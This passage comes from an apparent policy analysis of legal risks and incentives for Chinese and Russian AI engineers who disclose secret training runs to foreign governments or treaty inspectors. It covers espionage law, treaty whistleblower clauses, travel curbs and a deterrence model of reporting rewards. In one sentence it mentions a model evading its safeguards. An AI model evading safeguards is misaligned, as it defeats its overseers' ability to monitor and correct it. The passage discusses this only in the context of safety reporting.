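| Sending internal records | China | Article 111, or Article 219-1 on trade secrets | How officials classify the records and assess the harm | Up to five years in ordinary cases; five years to life, or death, if the harm is serious enough |
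| Sending internal records | Russia | Treason by assistance or by disclosing a state secret | The purpose of the help, and later certification | 12 to 20 years, or life |
| Taking payment | China | Recovery of gains, on top of the penalty for the disclosure | Whether the case goes to court | Loss of the reward, with a fine or confiscation of property |
| Taking payment | Russia | Confiscation, on top of the penalty for the disclosure | Whether the engineer qualifies for the exemption | Loss of the reward on conviction |

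### A treaty inspectorate as the payer

If the offer came from the inspectorate of an AI treaty, Article 110 would be harder to use against the Chinese engineer, because the 2015 explanation refers to bodies that foreign governments set up to work against China. Article 111 would still apply, since the inspectorate is a foreign organisation. Very little would change for the Russian engineer, because both the treason article and Article 275.1 explicitly name international organisations.

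The inspectorate's links with intelligence services could make Article 110 apply after all. Under the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, the treaty's technical body would pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the United States and China to support checks that build on each country's intelligence services. A Chinese investigator could therefore argue that sending a file to the inspectorate amounted to sending it to the CIA.

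The engineer is in a somewhat better legal position if their own country has joined the treaty. In Russia, two lesser risks would disappear, because Article 284.3 and the 2025 ground for listing someone as a foreign agent cover only international organisations to which Russia does not belong. The Russian engineer could also argue that checks Russia has accepted cannot be directed against its security. In China, Article 111 punishes people who "illegally" provide intelligence, so the engineer could argue that a disclosure China has agreed to allow is legal.

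These arguments would come up at a bad time, however, because a government that has joined a treaty and then hidden a forbidden project from inspectors has more to lose from disclosure than one that never joined. It would also be asking its own officials to assess the harm.

### Whistleblower clauses in the proposals

Article X of the draft agreement by Scher and colleagues protects anyone who, in good faith, gives credible information about a violation to the coalition or to any member state. It lists undeclared data centres and prohibited training among the violations, and employees and suppliers among the people protected. An engineer who answered a member state's reward offer would therefore qualify for protection.

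Member states may not dismiss, prosecute or imprison informants, or restrict their movement. Confidentiality agreements cannot block a protected disclosure. Members must also offer informants and their families asylum or humanitarian protection, supply travel documents and arrange safe transit. A state that mistreats an informant violates the treaty, whose Executive Council can respond with extra monitoring, an order to give up AI hardware, or a call for sanctions.

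Much of the draft borrows from arms control treaties, but this part fills a gap in one of them. Scher and colleagues note that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and its inspection system don't protect informants from their own governments unless national law does. For asylum, they suggest building on the 1951 Refugee Convention, although states might have to amend it so that persecution for AI whistleblowing clearly qualifies. They also cite a 1992 American law that offered up to 750 visas to scientists from the former Soviet Union and the Baltic states who had worked in fields such as nuclear and chemical weapons.

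Article X mentions "incentives" but sets no reward, and the commentary warns that rewards might look like paying citizens to defect. Scher's own 2026 paper goes further, using the SEC's reward programme as its model.

Other proposals, such as Baker and colleagues' plan for staff visits to a secured building, do more to hide the contact, which would protect an engineer whose government ignores its promises. The draft agreement protects engineers less because it provides for interviews with researchers but lets their home state oversee them to guard against misconduct. Few engineers would report a secret project while an official from their own government was listening.

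Two other clauses undermine the draft's protection for a Chinese engineer in particular. The technical body must protect informants' identities, but it must also give China everything it receives, including reports about China. Removing the engineer's name would do little to hide who made the report if only three people had access to the records. A surprise inspection of a suspected site also requires consensus on the Executive Council, whose initial members are the United States and China. China could therefore learn what the engineer had reported and then block the inspection that would confirm it.

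Scher and colleagues would presumably reply that neither power would sign a treaty that let the other withhold evidence from it. They may well be right, in which case the features that make the treaty acceptable to China also make it dangerous for a Chinese informant.

### Could a treaty work without new secrecy laws?

If China and Russia joined such a treaty but left their secrecy laws unchanged, prosecuting the engineer would breach the treaty. But a Chinese or Russian judge would hear the case, and the engineer would need a rule that this judge was willing to apply.

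On paper, Article 15 of Russia's constitution gives treaties priority over ordinary laws, so a defence lawyer could argue that the treaty overrides the treason article. However, a 2020 constitutional amendment lets Russia refuse to carry out decisions of international bodies if they rest on a reading of a treaty that conflicts with its constitution. A finding by the Executive Council that the prosecution was retaliation might therefore have no effect. Russia could also leave the treaty, as it left the Council of Europe.

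China's constitution does not specify whether treaties or ordinary laws take precedence. A lawyer could base an argument on the word "illegally" in Article 111, but Article 110 has no such word. If officials treated the inspectorate as a front for foreign intelligence, the treaty would hardly matter.

The engineer's case would also take time to reach a judge. By then, officers would have detained the engineer and a secrecy department would have assessed the harm. The trial would probably be closed to the public. The authorities could also keep the treaty out of the case by charging a different crime, such as the theft of trade secrets.

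The hardest case would be an honest mistake, such as reporting a cluster that was only answering customers' queries, which the treaty allows. The engineer would have sent a foreign body the records of lawful work at a Chinese or Russian company. Article X seems to cover this if the information was credible and the engineer acted in good faith, but a prosecutor in the engineer's own country would be the first to judge whether those conditions were met.

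A treaty alone could therefore give the engineer some legal arguments and a country to flee to, but it could not make the disclosure safe. Both states would also have to, at least, exempt reports to the inspectorate from their espionage and treason laws and stop their officials from certifying the reported records as secret afterwards.

### Engineers abroad, foreigners, volunteers and silent colleagues

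Living abroad protects the engineer from arrest, but China can still hold them liable because its Criminal Law covers serious crimes that citizens commit in other countries. Under border rules that took effect on 15 September 2026, a citizen whose crimes abroad endanger national security can be barred from leaving China for six months to three years after returning, according to ABC News' *China can block citizens from leaving over national security* (2026).

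The danger for a Russian living abroad comes from visiting home. According to a Mediazona report that EUAA cites, the man who received 15 years for giving $500 to a Ukrainian foundation was an IT specialist visiting Russia. Russia could imprison him without extraditing him, and without anyone having recruited him.

A foreign engineer in Hangzhou is subject to the same criminal articles as a Chinese one. For lesser violations, Article 66 of the Counter-Espionage Law also allows the MSS to order foreigners to leave the country or deport them, with a ten-year ban on returning. Foreigners cannot appeal the deportation decision, though some may want to leave anyway.

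Citizenship matters more in Russia. A foreigner cannot commit treason under Russian law, and sending public documents to a foreign ministry would not be espionage unless a foreign intelligence service had asked for them. The most likely charge would be confidential cooperation, which legislators reportedly extended to foreigners in December 2024. A foreign engineer could face three to eight years in prison, while a Russian colleague who sent the same documents might face 12 years to life.

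Refusing the money would make little difference to criminal liability, because neither Article 111 nor the Russian treason article requires payment. An unpaid informant would avoid fines tied to the gain, and prosecutors could not cite money as a motive. The informant might also find it easier to show good faith under a treaty, although Article X does not require informants to refuse payment.

In both countries, a colleague who knows and stays silent is at less legal risk than the engineer. In China, the colleague would breach the duty to report but would face a specific penalty only after refusing to give officers information. Managers there are at greater risk than the colleague. Under Article 56, the security service can summon them for a talk if their company neglected its precautions against espionage and then failed to correct this, and in serious cases the authorities can discipline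 them personally. In Russia, Articles 275 to 276.1 don't make silence an offence, but a colleague who lends the engineer a password has helped and could face the same treason charge.

### Travel limits on AI staff

Many of the people with the best evidence about Chinese AI projects already need permission to travel abroad. Bloomberg Law's *China Expands Travel Curbs to Top AI Talent at Private Firms* (2026) reported in May that government agencies had begun to require official approval for foreign trips by people in advanced AI work whom they considered strategically important. The report relied on anonymous sources and named Alibaba and DeepSeek among the companies affected.

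Fortune (2026) reported that Beijing had for years held the passports of academics, public employees and managers of state-owned companies. The focus on AI and the extension to private companies were new, and the restrictions also covered start-up founders. *Največji strokovnjaki za umetno inteligenco ne smejo potovati v tujino* (2026), in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, reported that by the end of September the rules had been extended to spouses and children, and that even a short private trip required approval from the central authorities in Beijing.

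The border rules of September 2026 added a possible exit ban for people who endanger China's industrial or technological security by breaking the rules on exporting or importing technology. China's internet regulator responded to public concern by saying that the measures target illegal activity, not ordinary travellers. An engineer who sends training records abroad might count as an illegal exporter of technology even if no court convicts them of espionage.

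Controls of this kind do not have to cover many people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the world's top AI companies together employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced work. A data centre technician who could read the power meters might not be considered important enough to cover, which could make it easier for them to take evidence to a foreign embassy.

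The draft agreement would do little about these limits. It bans restricting an informant's movement only when this is done in retaliation, and a rule that already covers every senior researcher is not retaliation against any of them. The agreement could require members to let AI staff travel, but China would then have to give up a policy that it also uses to keep talent and trade secrets at home.

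In May 2026, the MSS also warned the public that foreign spy agencies were targeting AI and rare earths, among other sectors, according to a headline in Global Times. The ministry wants people to be suspicious of clients who keep asking for sensitive parameters or internal materials, which is roughly what a foreign reward offer requests.

The closest Russian travel restriction, backed by Article 283.2 of the Criminal Code, depends on security clearance rather than occupation. The Moscow engineer has never had clearance, so the article would not prevent the engineer from travelling. That could change if the company took on defence work and the engineer obtained clearance for it.

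### An American employee who sells AI secrets to China

The United States would prosecute an employee who sold AI secrets to the Chinese government too. In the best-known recent case, Linwei Ding, a Chinese national, joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Prosecutors said that he began copying files in 2022, while a Chinese technology startup was trying to recruit him. According to Business Today's *Ex-Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology for Chinese startup* (2026), the files described Google's AI chips and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. Ding then founded his own company in China to train large AI models.

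In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. The US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage* presented this as theft for China's benefit. In August, Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit the Chinese government, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026).

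Prosecutors had evidence that Ding boasted of his ties to Chinese state bodies in November 2023, but he had copied the files earlier. Courthouse News quotes the judge as calling it "too great a leap" to infer from those boasts what Ding had intended the previous spring.

Each espionage count carried up to 15 years in prison, and each theft count up to 10. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison for the thefts. Miller (2026) reports in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* that Ding must also serve two years of supervised release and pay nearly $190,000 in restitution.

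The State Department imposed sanctions on Ding's business network in October 2026, while he was appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. Hess (2026) reported in *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft* that the sanctions applied to five Chinese entities.

Two other recent American cases, neither involving AI, brought longer sentences, but these were still far below the Russian minimum for treason. Chenguang Gong, a dual citizen of the United States and China, pleaded guilty to stealing trade secrets about missile-detection technology and received 46 months, according to the US Department of Justice. He had transferred more than 3,600 files. Thomas Weir Pauken II, an American who had lived in China, received two years for acting as a Chinese agent inside the United States, according to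 the department's *American Citizen who Worked as an Agent for the PRC Sentenced* (2026).

An American employee who answered a public reward offer from Beijing would probably fare worse in court than Ding. The employee would know that the buyer was the Chinese government, so prosecutors would have little trouble proving the element they could not prove against Ding. If the records also counted as national defence information, the Espionage Act would allow a life sentence, or death in a few cases, such as when the disclosure directly concerns nuclear weapons.

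Claiming that the records exposed a forbidden American training run would not help the employee much. US trade secrets law protects people who confidentially report a suspected crime to American officials or to a lawyer, but not people who report it to a foreign government. An American engineer would therefore need the same change in national law as the Chinese and Russian engineers, but would have a much better chance in court. Chhabria let Ding remain free until sentencing and publicly overturned half of the jury's verdict, while researchers have found no acquittals in Russian treason and espionage cases since the invasion of Ukraine.

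## Whether rewards for reporting deter insiders

An engineer who might spend ten years in prison for answering a foreign reward offer also has to judge the chance of being caught. A reward for reporting doesn't change the prison sentence, but it should make capture more likely because it gives colleagues a reason to call the security service. Simple arithmetic shows that a few more colleagues willing to report could raise the chance of capture considerably, but it is much less clear that money makes colleagues more willing to report.

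### The engineer's bet

Let p be the chance that the foreign government pays, R the reward, d the chance that the engineer's own state catches them, and L the loss if it does, with prison and everything else converted into money. An engineer who cared only about money would gain from answering if

pR > dL

Dividing both sides by d gives pR/d, the largest loss worth risking.

Suppose that n colleagues might notice something and that each independently reports it with chance r. The chance that none of them reports is (1 − r)^n. The state might also catch the engineer without their help, for instance by tracing the payment, with chance d0. The engineer escapes only if no colleague reports and the state finds nothing by itself, so

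d = 1 − (1 − d0)(1 − r)^n

In an example with invented numbers, the foreign government offers $5 million and the engineer has a 20% chance of collecting it, so the offer is worth $1 million on average. Ten colleagues might notice, and there is a 5% chance of detection by other means. If each colleague has a 1% chance of reporting, the engineer's chance of escaping is 0.95 × 0.99^10, or about 86%. The chance of capture is therefore about 14%, and the largest loss worth risking is about $7.1 million. If each colleague has a 3% chance of reporting, the chance of capture rises to about 30% and the largest loss worth risking falls to about $3.3 million.

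Now suppose one offer in ten is a sting that always ends in capture and never pays. The engineer cannot tell which offers are genuine, so the average value of answering falls to $0.9 million and the chance of capture becomes 0.1 + 0.9d.

| Chance that each colleague reports | Capture, no stings | Largest loss worth risking | Capture, 10% stings | Largest loss worth risking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
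| 0% | 5% | $20.0 million | 14.5% | $6.2 million |
| 1% | 14% | $7.1 million | 23% | $4.0 million |
| 3% | 30% | $3.3 million | 37% | $2.4 million |
| 10% | 67% | $1.5 million | 70% | $1.3 million |

Stings make the most difference where colleagues rarely report, and very little where reporting is common. A state that runs stings with fake recruiters, as Russia does, therefore needs paid informants less than the importance of its secrets might suggest.

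The formula slightly overstates the engineer's gain because it assumes that someone who is captured keeps the money. If capture also means losing the reward, the thresholds fall from $7.1 million and $3.3 million to about $6.1 million and $2.3 million.

An engineer who values the possible loss at $5 million would answer a recruiter if there were a 1% chance of colleagues reporting, but not if there were a 3% chance. Someone who values the loss at $1 million would answer in both cases, and someone who values it at $20 million would answer in neither. The reporting reward changes the decision only for people in between. Because penalties in China and Russia are already severe, many insiders may value the loss far above that range, in which case the reward would deter few additional people.

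### Why $15,000 can offset millions

The foreign government would have to increase its offer from $5 million to about $10.6 million to offset that rise from 1% to 3%. The top band of China's reporting rewards starts at roughly $15,000.

A $15,000 reward can deter an engineer from pursuing $5 million because the two sums go to different people. The engineer would risk prison for money that might never arrive, while a colleague could earn $15,000 with a phone call, at much less risk. Any one of ten colleagues could make that call. The state pays only for tips that investigators confirm, but the fear of being reported affects every engineer who knows about the reward scheme, including those whom nobody would have reported.

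The engineer could try to outbid the state by offering a colleague $100,000 to keep quiet, but would have to confess to the colleague first, and then do the same with everyone else who might have noticed.

Rewards for reporting deter insiders less in a small project. With three colleagues instead of ten, a 3% chance that each one reports gives a 13% chance of capture, about the same as with ten colleagues at 1%. A state that hides a forbidden training run by confining it to a few vetted people also loses most of its potential informants, so it has to rely more on its own surveillance.

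Colleagues do not decide independently either, since they may share a loyalty to the team or a dislike of the security service. In the extreme case where all ten always act alike, a 3% chance of reporting gives only an 8% chance of capture, and the largest loss worth risking rises to $12.7 million. Pressure can also spread between colleagues. Estévez, Salihović and Sgourev's *Endogenous dynamics of denunciation* studies an inquisitorial trial of Waldensians, a Christian movement that the medieval Church treated as heretical, and analyses each denunciation as a response to pressure that then puts more pressure on the accused person's contacts. In a laboratory, this could mean silence until the first arrest and a rush of reports afterwards, too late to help catch the first engineer but in time to expose anyone who had helped.

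### Conscience, family, fear and bad guesses

Money matters much less to some engineers than the formula implies. Some would answer without any reward because they think the secret project could kill people, while others would see answering as treachery however large the reward.

Family can raise or lower the loss. Parents who stay behind may lose their jobs or their right to travel, but an offer of asylum for a spouse and children might be worth more to the engineer than the cash. Fear also makes the formula misleading, because many people would refuse a 14% chance of ten years in prison even if they knew the bet paid off on average.

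The engineer also has to guess every number in the formula. *Predictable Punishments* (Galle and Mungan, 2020) points out that a penalty's effect depends on how severe it seems to the person facing it, and that reliable information about this is scarce. The same is true of the chance that a colleague will report. Until someone calls the hotline, that chance affects the engineer only through the engineer's own guess about it.

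That guess is probably too high. *The incentives matrix* (Feldman and Lobel, 2010) used a survey experiment with more than 2,000 employees to compare rewards, legal duties, protections and penalties as ways to get people to report illegal conduct at work. According to *The Complexity of Disentangling Intrinsic and Extrinsic Compliance Motivations* (Feldman, 2011), respondents thought a large reward would influence other people, especially those outside their own workplace, much more than a duty to report would. They also expected to behave better than their colleagues, and their colleagues to behave better than strangers.

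An earlier study by Feldman similarly found that Silicon Valley employees thought others were significantly more likely than themselves to divulge trade secrets. If engineers in Hangzhou think the same way, a well-publicised reward could frighten them even if it never persuaded a colleague to report anyone. However, the study surveyed American employees, none of whom faced a treason charge.

### Certainty and severity

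In the formula, doubling the chance of capture has the same effect as doubling the loss. Criminologists more often find that the chance of punishment deters people more than its severity does. If that applied here, a reporting reward would be a better way to deter insiders than a longer sentence.

However, Feldman cites a 1986 paper by Raymond Paternoster and Leeann Iovanni which argued that neither the certainty nor the severity of punishment could explain delinquent behaviour. He also cites work suggesting that people often do not know what the law says, though this probably applies less to AI engineers whose employers train them in counter-espionage.

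*Internal whistleblowing systems without proper sanctions may backfire* (2023) describes an experiment closer to the workplace. Misconduct spread quickly from person to person when participants had no whistleblowing system or did not use the one they had. When the researchers made punishment both severe and certain, participants became willing to report and misconduct fell substantially. It is hard to tell whether severity or certainty mattered more. Both the participants and the people they reported also risked far less than an engineer would.

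The result still suggests that the weak point in China and Russia is detection, which rewards for reporting are supposed to improve. Both states already punish severely, and Russian courts almost never acquit, so detection is the least certain step.

Vague laws may also deter people. Feldman and Doron Teichman found that participants were less willing to do something harmful when the payment the law demanded for it was uncertain rather than fixed, even though the payments were otherwise equal. The effect was not statistically significant on every measure. An engineer who cannot tell whether electricity records are a state secret might react the same way.

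### Paying people to report their colleagues

The best test of whether money makes people report their colleagues comes from Afghan schools. For *Reporting Peers’ Wrongdoing*, Fiorin (2020) ran a confidential telephone survey of 2,040 employees in 151 schools, asking which colleagues had been absent from work. He offered a randomly chosen group money for each absent colleague they named. He also randomly assigned employees to be told either that their reports might go to the education ministry, with examples of the penalties, or that the ministry would never see them.

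| Share of employees who reported an absence | No reward | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Colleagues might face penalties | 15% | 10% |
| Colleagues would not face penalties | 6% | 12% |

In Fiorin's study, offering money nearly doubled reporting when a report could not harm a colleague, but cut reporting by about a third when it could. The reward was the same size in both groups, so its size cannot explain the difference. In separate interviews, 42% of employees thought it wrong to report a colleague without payment, and 69% thought it wrong to do so for money. Fiorin concludes that many people dislike taking money to harm a colleague.

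If a reward had the same effect in an AI laboratory, it would make espionage safer for the engineer. If the chance that each colleague reports fell by a third, from 3% to 2%, the largest loss worth risking would rise from $3.3 million to about $4.5 million.

Espionage is very different from teacher absence, and the difference could make people more or less reluctant to report a colleague. A report that might send a colleague to prison for life should trouble people more than one that might cost a teacher some pay. But people may also be much angrier at a colleague who sells secrets to a foreign government, and may feel no loyalty to them. In Fiorin's study, rewards reduced reporting only in schools where most employees objected to paid reports. The Chinese state works hard to present informants as patriots and can give them a certificate instead of cash, which may avoid this objection.

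Feldman and Lobel also found that rewards sometimes reduce reporting. Their respondents thought better of people who reported under threat of a fine than of people who reported for an award. The type of incentive made little difference to respondents who already felt strongly about reporting, but some types influenced those who felt less strongly. China combines a reward with a legal duty to report, so informants can accept the money and still justify the report, to themselves and others, as something the law required.

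A scale that pays more for serious cases may also lead a colleague to wait until a case becomes serious. Florida Atlantic University describes an experiment on reporting fraud in which minimum thresholds for rewards made people more likely to delay reporting strategically. James Wainberg, one of the researchers, called the effect a "hijacking of the moral decision frame" by money. On China's scale, a colleague could earn more by reporting the engineer after the records have gone abroad than by reporting the first copied file. China gives priority to the first report, which weakens the incentive to wait.

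Fear of retaliation may matter more than the size of the reward. Three-quarters of Fiorin's respondents thought that reporting might get them into trouble, and these respondents were about eight percentage points less likely to report than the others. Fiorin notes that confidentiality gives them little protection when only a few people could have seen what happened.

### Informers in Spain, Russia and East Germany

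*Denunciation and Social Control* (Bergemann, 2017) uses historical records to compare denunciations that people made under pressure or for a benefit with those they volunteered. The penalties in these cases were much heavier than those for missing school.

His Spanish evidence comes from complaints to the Inquisition between 1486 and 1502. The inquisitors were looking for conversos (Jews who had become Christians, and their descendants) who secretly kept Jewish customs. Until 1500, conversos who came forward during a grace period and told everything they knew, including about others, were supposed to escape trial and burning. The inquisitors then dropped the promise and changed nothing else. After the change, the share of denunciations that named someone already dead fell from 25% to 5%, and the share that named someone in the same village rose from 48% to 63%.

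People who needed to satisfy the authorities had apparently chosen names they could give with little harm to themselves. Once the incentive ended, they accused living neighbours, often for revenge. Bergemann argues that a repressive state gets the most control for the least effort when it offers nothing and lets people pursue their own quarrels. He illustrates this with Nazi Germany, which had about one Gestapo officer for every 10,000 residents, and the Soviet Union, which relied more on coercion and had one secret police officer for every 500.

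In seventeenth-century Russia, anyone could accuse another person of treason against the tsar. Bergemann compared 234 denunciations by free people with 177 by prisoners, who believed that useful information might get them released. Officials judged 74% of the prisoners' accusations to be fabricated, compared with 28% of the free people's. Among those who admitted lying and gave a reason, 2% of the prisoners mentioned spite, compared with 18% of the free people.

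These incentives were protection from burning and release from jail, so they are weak evidence of how a cash payment would work. Prisoners may also have already been more inclined to lie. China's conditions deal with part of the problem, because a tip about a dead man or a distant stranger would hardly help to stop an offence, so it would earn no reward.

Bergemann's volunteers have more in common with people in an AI company. They tended to accuse people they knew well and, though the evidence is less clear, people of similar status. An engineer competing with a colleague for a promotion might likewise call the hotline without being offered a reward. Russians today do denounce one another without a published scale of rewards. CEPA, an American think tank, describes a pensioner who reported an artist for replacing supermarket price tags with anti-war statements, an offence for which the artist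 faced up to ten years in prison. Anyone in the shop could see those price tags, however, so the case is weaker evidence that people would report secret recruitment without a reward.

The best-known evidence on how informing affects a whole society comes from East Germany. Its secret police, the Stasi, had a dense network of informers, which was denser in some regions than in others. *The Long-Term Costs of Government Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2021) compared places on either side of internal borders and found that more spying led to lasting distrust of other people and of institutions after reunification. The 2019 version also reported lower incomes, more unemployment and less self-employment.

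*The Economic Costs of Mass Surveillance* (Lichter, Löffler and Siegloch, 2015), an earlier version of the paper, found that counties that had had more spies produced fewer patents per person and had larger population losses throughout the 1990s and 2000s. The patent result is the most relevant to AI research, but it deserves less confidence than the one on trust because the abstracts of the 2019 and 2021 versions do not mention patents. Patenting may also have been lower because inventive people moved away.

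A hotline that pays for occasional tips is much less intrusive than the Stasi. But the effects in East Germany lasted long after the informers had gone, so trust might not return quickly if a state abolished its rewards. None of these results shows whether informers stopped people from passing on secrets.

### What informers cost the state

Even a low rate of false accusation produces many innocent suspects when few people are guilty. Suppose that a company has 1,000 engineers, one of whom has accepted a foreign offer, and that ten colleagues watch each engineer. Each colleague has a 3% chance of reporting a guilty engineer and a 0.1% chance of reporting an innocent one. On average, colleagues would report about ten innocent engineers, and they would have a 26% chance of reporting the guilty one. These numbers are also invented, but innocent suspects would still outnumber guilty ones unless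 false reports were extremely rare.

The evidence on false reports is mixed. Fiorin found that rewards did not make accusations less accurate, and that employees whom auditors found absent were three times as likely as others to be reported. *Whistle-Blower Protection* (Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider, 2017), a laboratory experiment on corporate fraud, found that easily available protection for whistleblowers increased both truthful and fraudulent claims. The fraudulent claims gave prosecutors less reason to investigate, which weakened deterrence. If investigators followed up only half their tips, the largest loss worth risking in the example would rise from $3.3 million to about $5.5 million.

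Researchers may also avoid legal contact with foreigners. An engineer who sees that colleagues can earn money by reporting odd behaviour has a reason to skip a conference dinner or ignore an email from a foreign university. Russia's hypersonics researchers protested about this after the third arrest at their institute. The state wants its scientists to learn what foreigners are doing as well as to protect its secrets.

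Safety problems could go unreported for the same reason. An engineer who suspects that a model is evading its safeguards would normally copy logs, ask other teams what they have seen and perhaps write to an outside researcher. To a colleague hoping for a reward, this looks much like gathering secrets. *For Whistleblowing, Bigger Rewards Can Backfire*, from the McCombs School of Business, describes research by accounting professor Ronghuo Zheng suggesting that oversized rewards for outside reporting can discourage people from discussing problems inside a company and so delay repairs. Zheng studied corporate whistleblowing, but staff who fear being reported by their colleagues have even more reason to keep quiet. A foreign reward offer could also reduce internal discussion, because managers who fear leaks may tell their staff less.

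Reporting rewards can even hurt a state that keeps its agreements. Suppose a rival government thinks there is a 20% chance that the state has a secret project, and a 60% chance that an insider would reveal such a project if it existed. If nobody comes forward, the rival can reasonably lower its estimate to about 9%. But if fear of being reported cuts the chance of disclosure to 10%, the rival can lower its estimate only to about 18%. An honest state then finds it harder to convince others that it has nothing to hide.

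### Planted informants

A state can also respond directly to the foreign offer by sending someone who pretends to be an insider, whom intelligence services call a dangle. The dangle might supply false records of a training run at an ordinary data centre, so that inspectors find nothing and the government that paid for the records looks foolish. That government would then be much more sceptical of the next engineer, who has real records.

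In the formula, this scepticism lowers p. If it halves the engineer's chance of payment from 20% to 10%, the largest loss worth risking halves too, from $3.3 million to $1.7 million. The foreign government would have to double its reward to compensate, which would attract more swindlers. The experiment by Mechtenberg and colleagues is only loosely analogous, because the false claims in it came from employees acting in their own interest rather than from a hostile state.

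The buyer can protect itself by paying only for what it can confirm, as Baker and colleagues advise. But insiders with excellent access are then more likely to be paid, and they are also the easiest for investigators to identify. An honest technician who has seen only one suspicious power reading may never be paid.

Planted informants are also risky for the state that sends them. They need some true details to be believable, and those details may help the other side. A history of deception also makes people less likely to listen when a real insider comes forward with evidence of a danger that the state's own leaders do not know about.

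### People who volunteer anyway

The CIA says that Chinese insiders still come forward. It told CBS News in 2026 that its earlier Mandarin videos had "reached millions of people and inspired new sources", but declined to give figures. An official told CNN that the campaign had helped cultivate new sources inside China. The agency had released two of the videos in May 2025, after what it described as successful efforts to enlist Russians. Another official told Reuters at the time, "If it weren't working, we wouldn't be making more videos."

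That argument is weak, because organisations often continue campaigns that do not work. The CIA also benefits from the claim, which may encourage hesitant officials and make the MSS suspicious of loyal ones. Still, secrecy would prevent the agency from proving its success even if the claim were true.

Audience figures for the CIA's recruitment videos do not show whether rewards for reporting deter insiders. Bin Xie, an online critic of the Chinese Communist Party, counted more than 100 million YouTube views in ten months, according to The Washington Times (2026). Two videos from the previous 30 days accounted for 82 million. Many of the viewers may live outside China, which blocks YouTube, although the CIA is confident that its videos get through. Global Voices' *The CIA is trying to recruit Chinese spies for the US government* (2025) found that many Chinese people considered the videos unappealing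 even though they dealt with common anxieties about one-party rule.

A former American official told Stars and Stripes (2025) that the CIA's recruitment of new agents had fallen by double-digit percentages since 2019. The figure is worldwide and the precise numbers are secret, so it cannot show whether Chinese reporting rewards contributed to the decline. Technical surveillance could easily explain more of it than the rewards do.

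Past failures to protect informants probably deter people too. China killed or imprisoned many American sources between 2010 and 2012, according to reports cited by L'Orient Today. An engineer who remembers this may doubt that a foreign government can keep a secret. In the example, raising the chance of detection by other means from 5% to 20% lowers the largest loss worth risking from $7.1 million to $3.6 million, even if the chance that colleagues report is only 1%. A foreign government that handles informants carelessly could therefore deter people almost as much as tripling colleagues' willingness to report would.

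The CIA's videos don't specify a payment, so at least some of the people they may have inspired probably acted out of anger, fear or conviction, perhaps hoping for money later. A slightly higher risk may not stop them.

A foreign government needs very few insiders to answer its offer. Feldman observes that a company keeps a trade secret only if everyone stays loyal, whereas only some of the staff need to come forward to expose wrongdoing. Suppose that 500 people have useful evidence about a secret project and that each has an independent 0.5% chance of answering an offer. The chance that at least one answers is about 92%. If reporting rewards halve each person's willingness, the chance is still 71%. The rewards would have to cut willingness by nine-tenths to bring the chance down to 22%, and even then the one who answers might be the only person with conclusive records.
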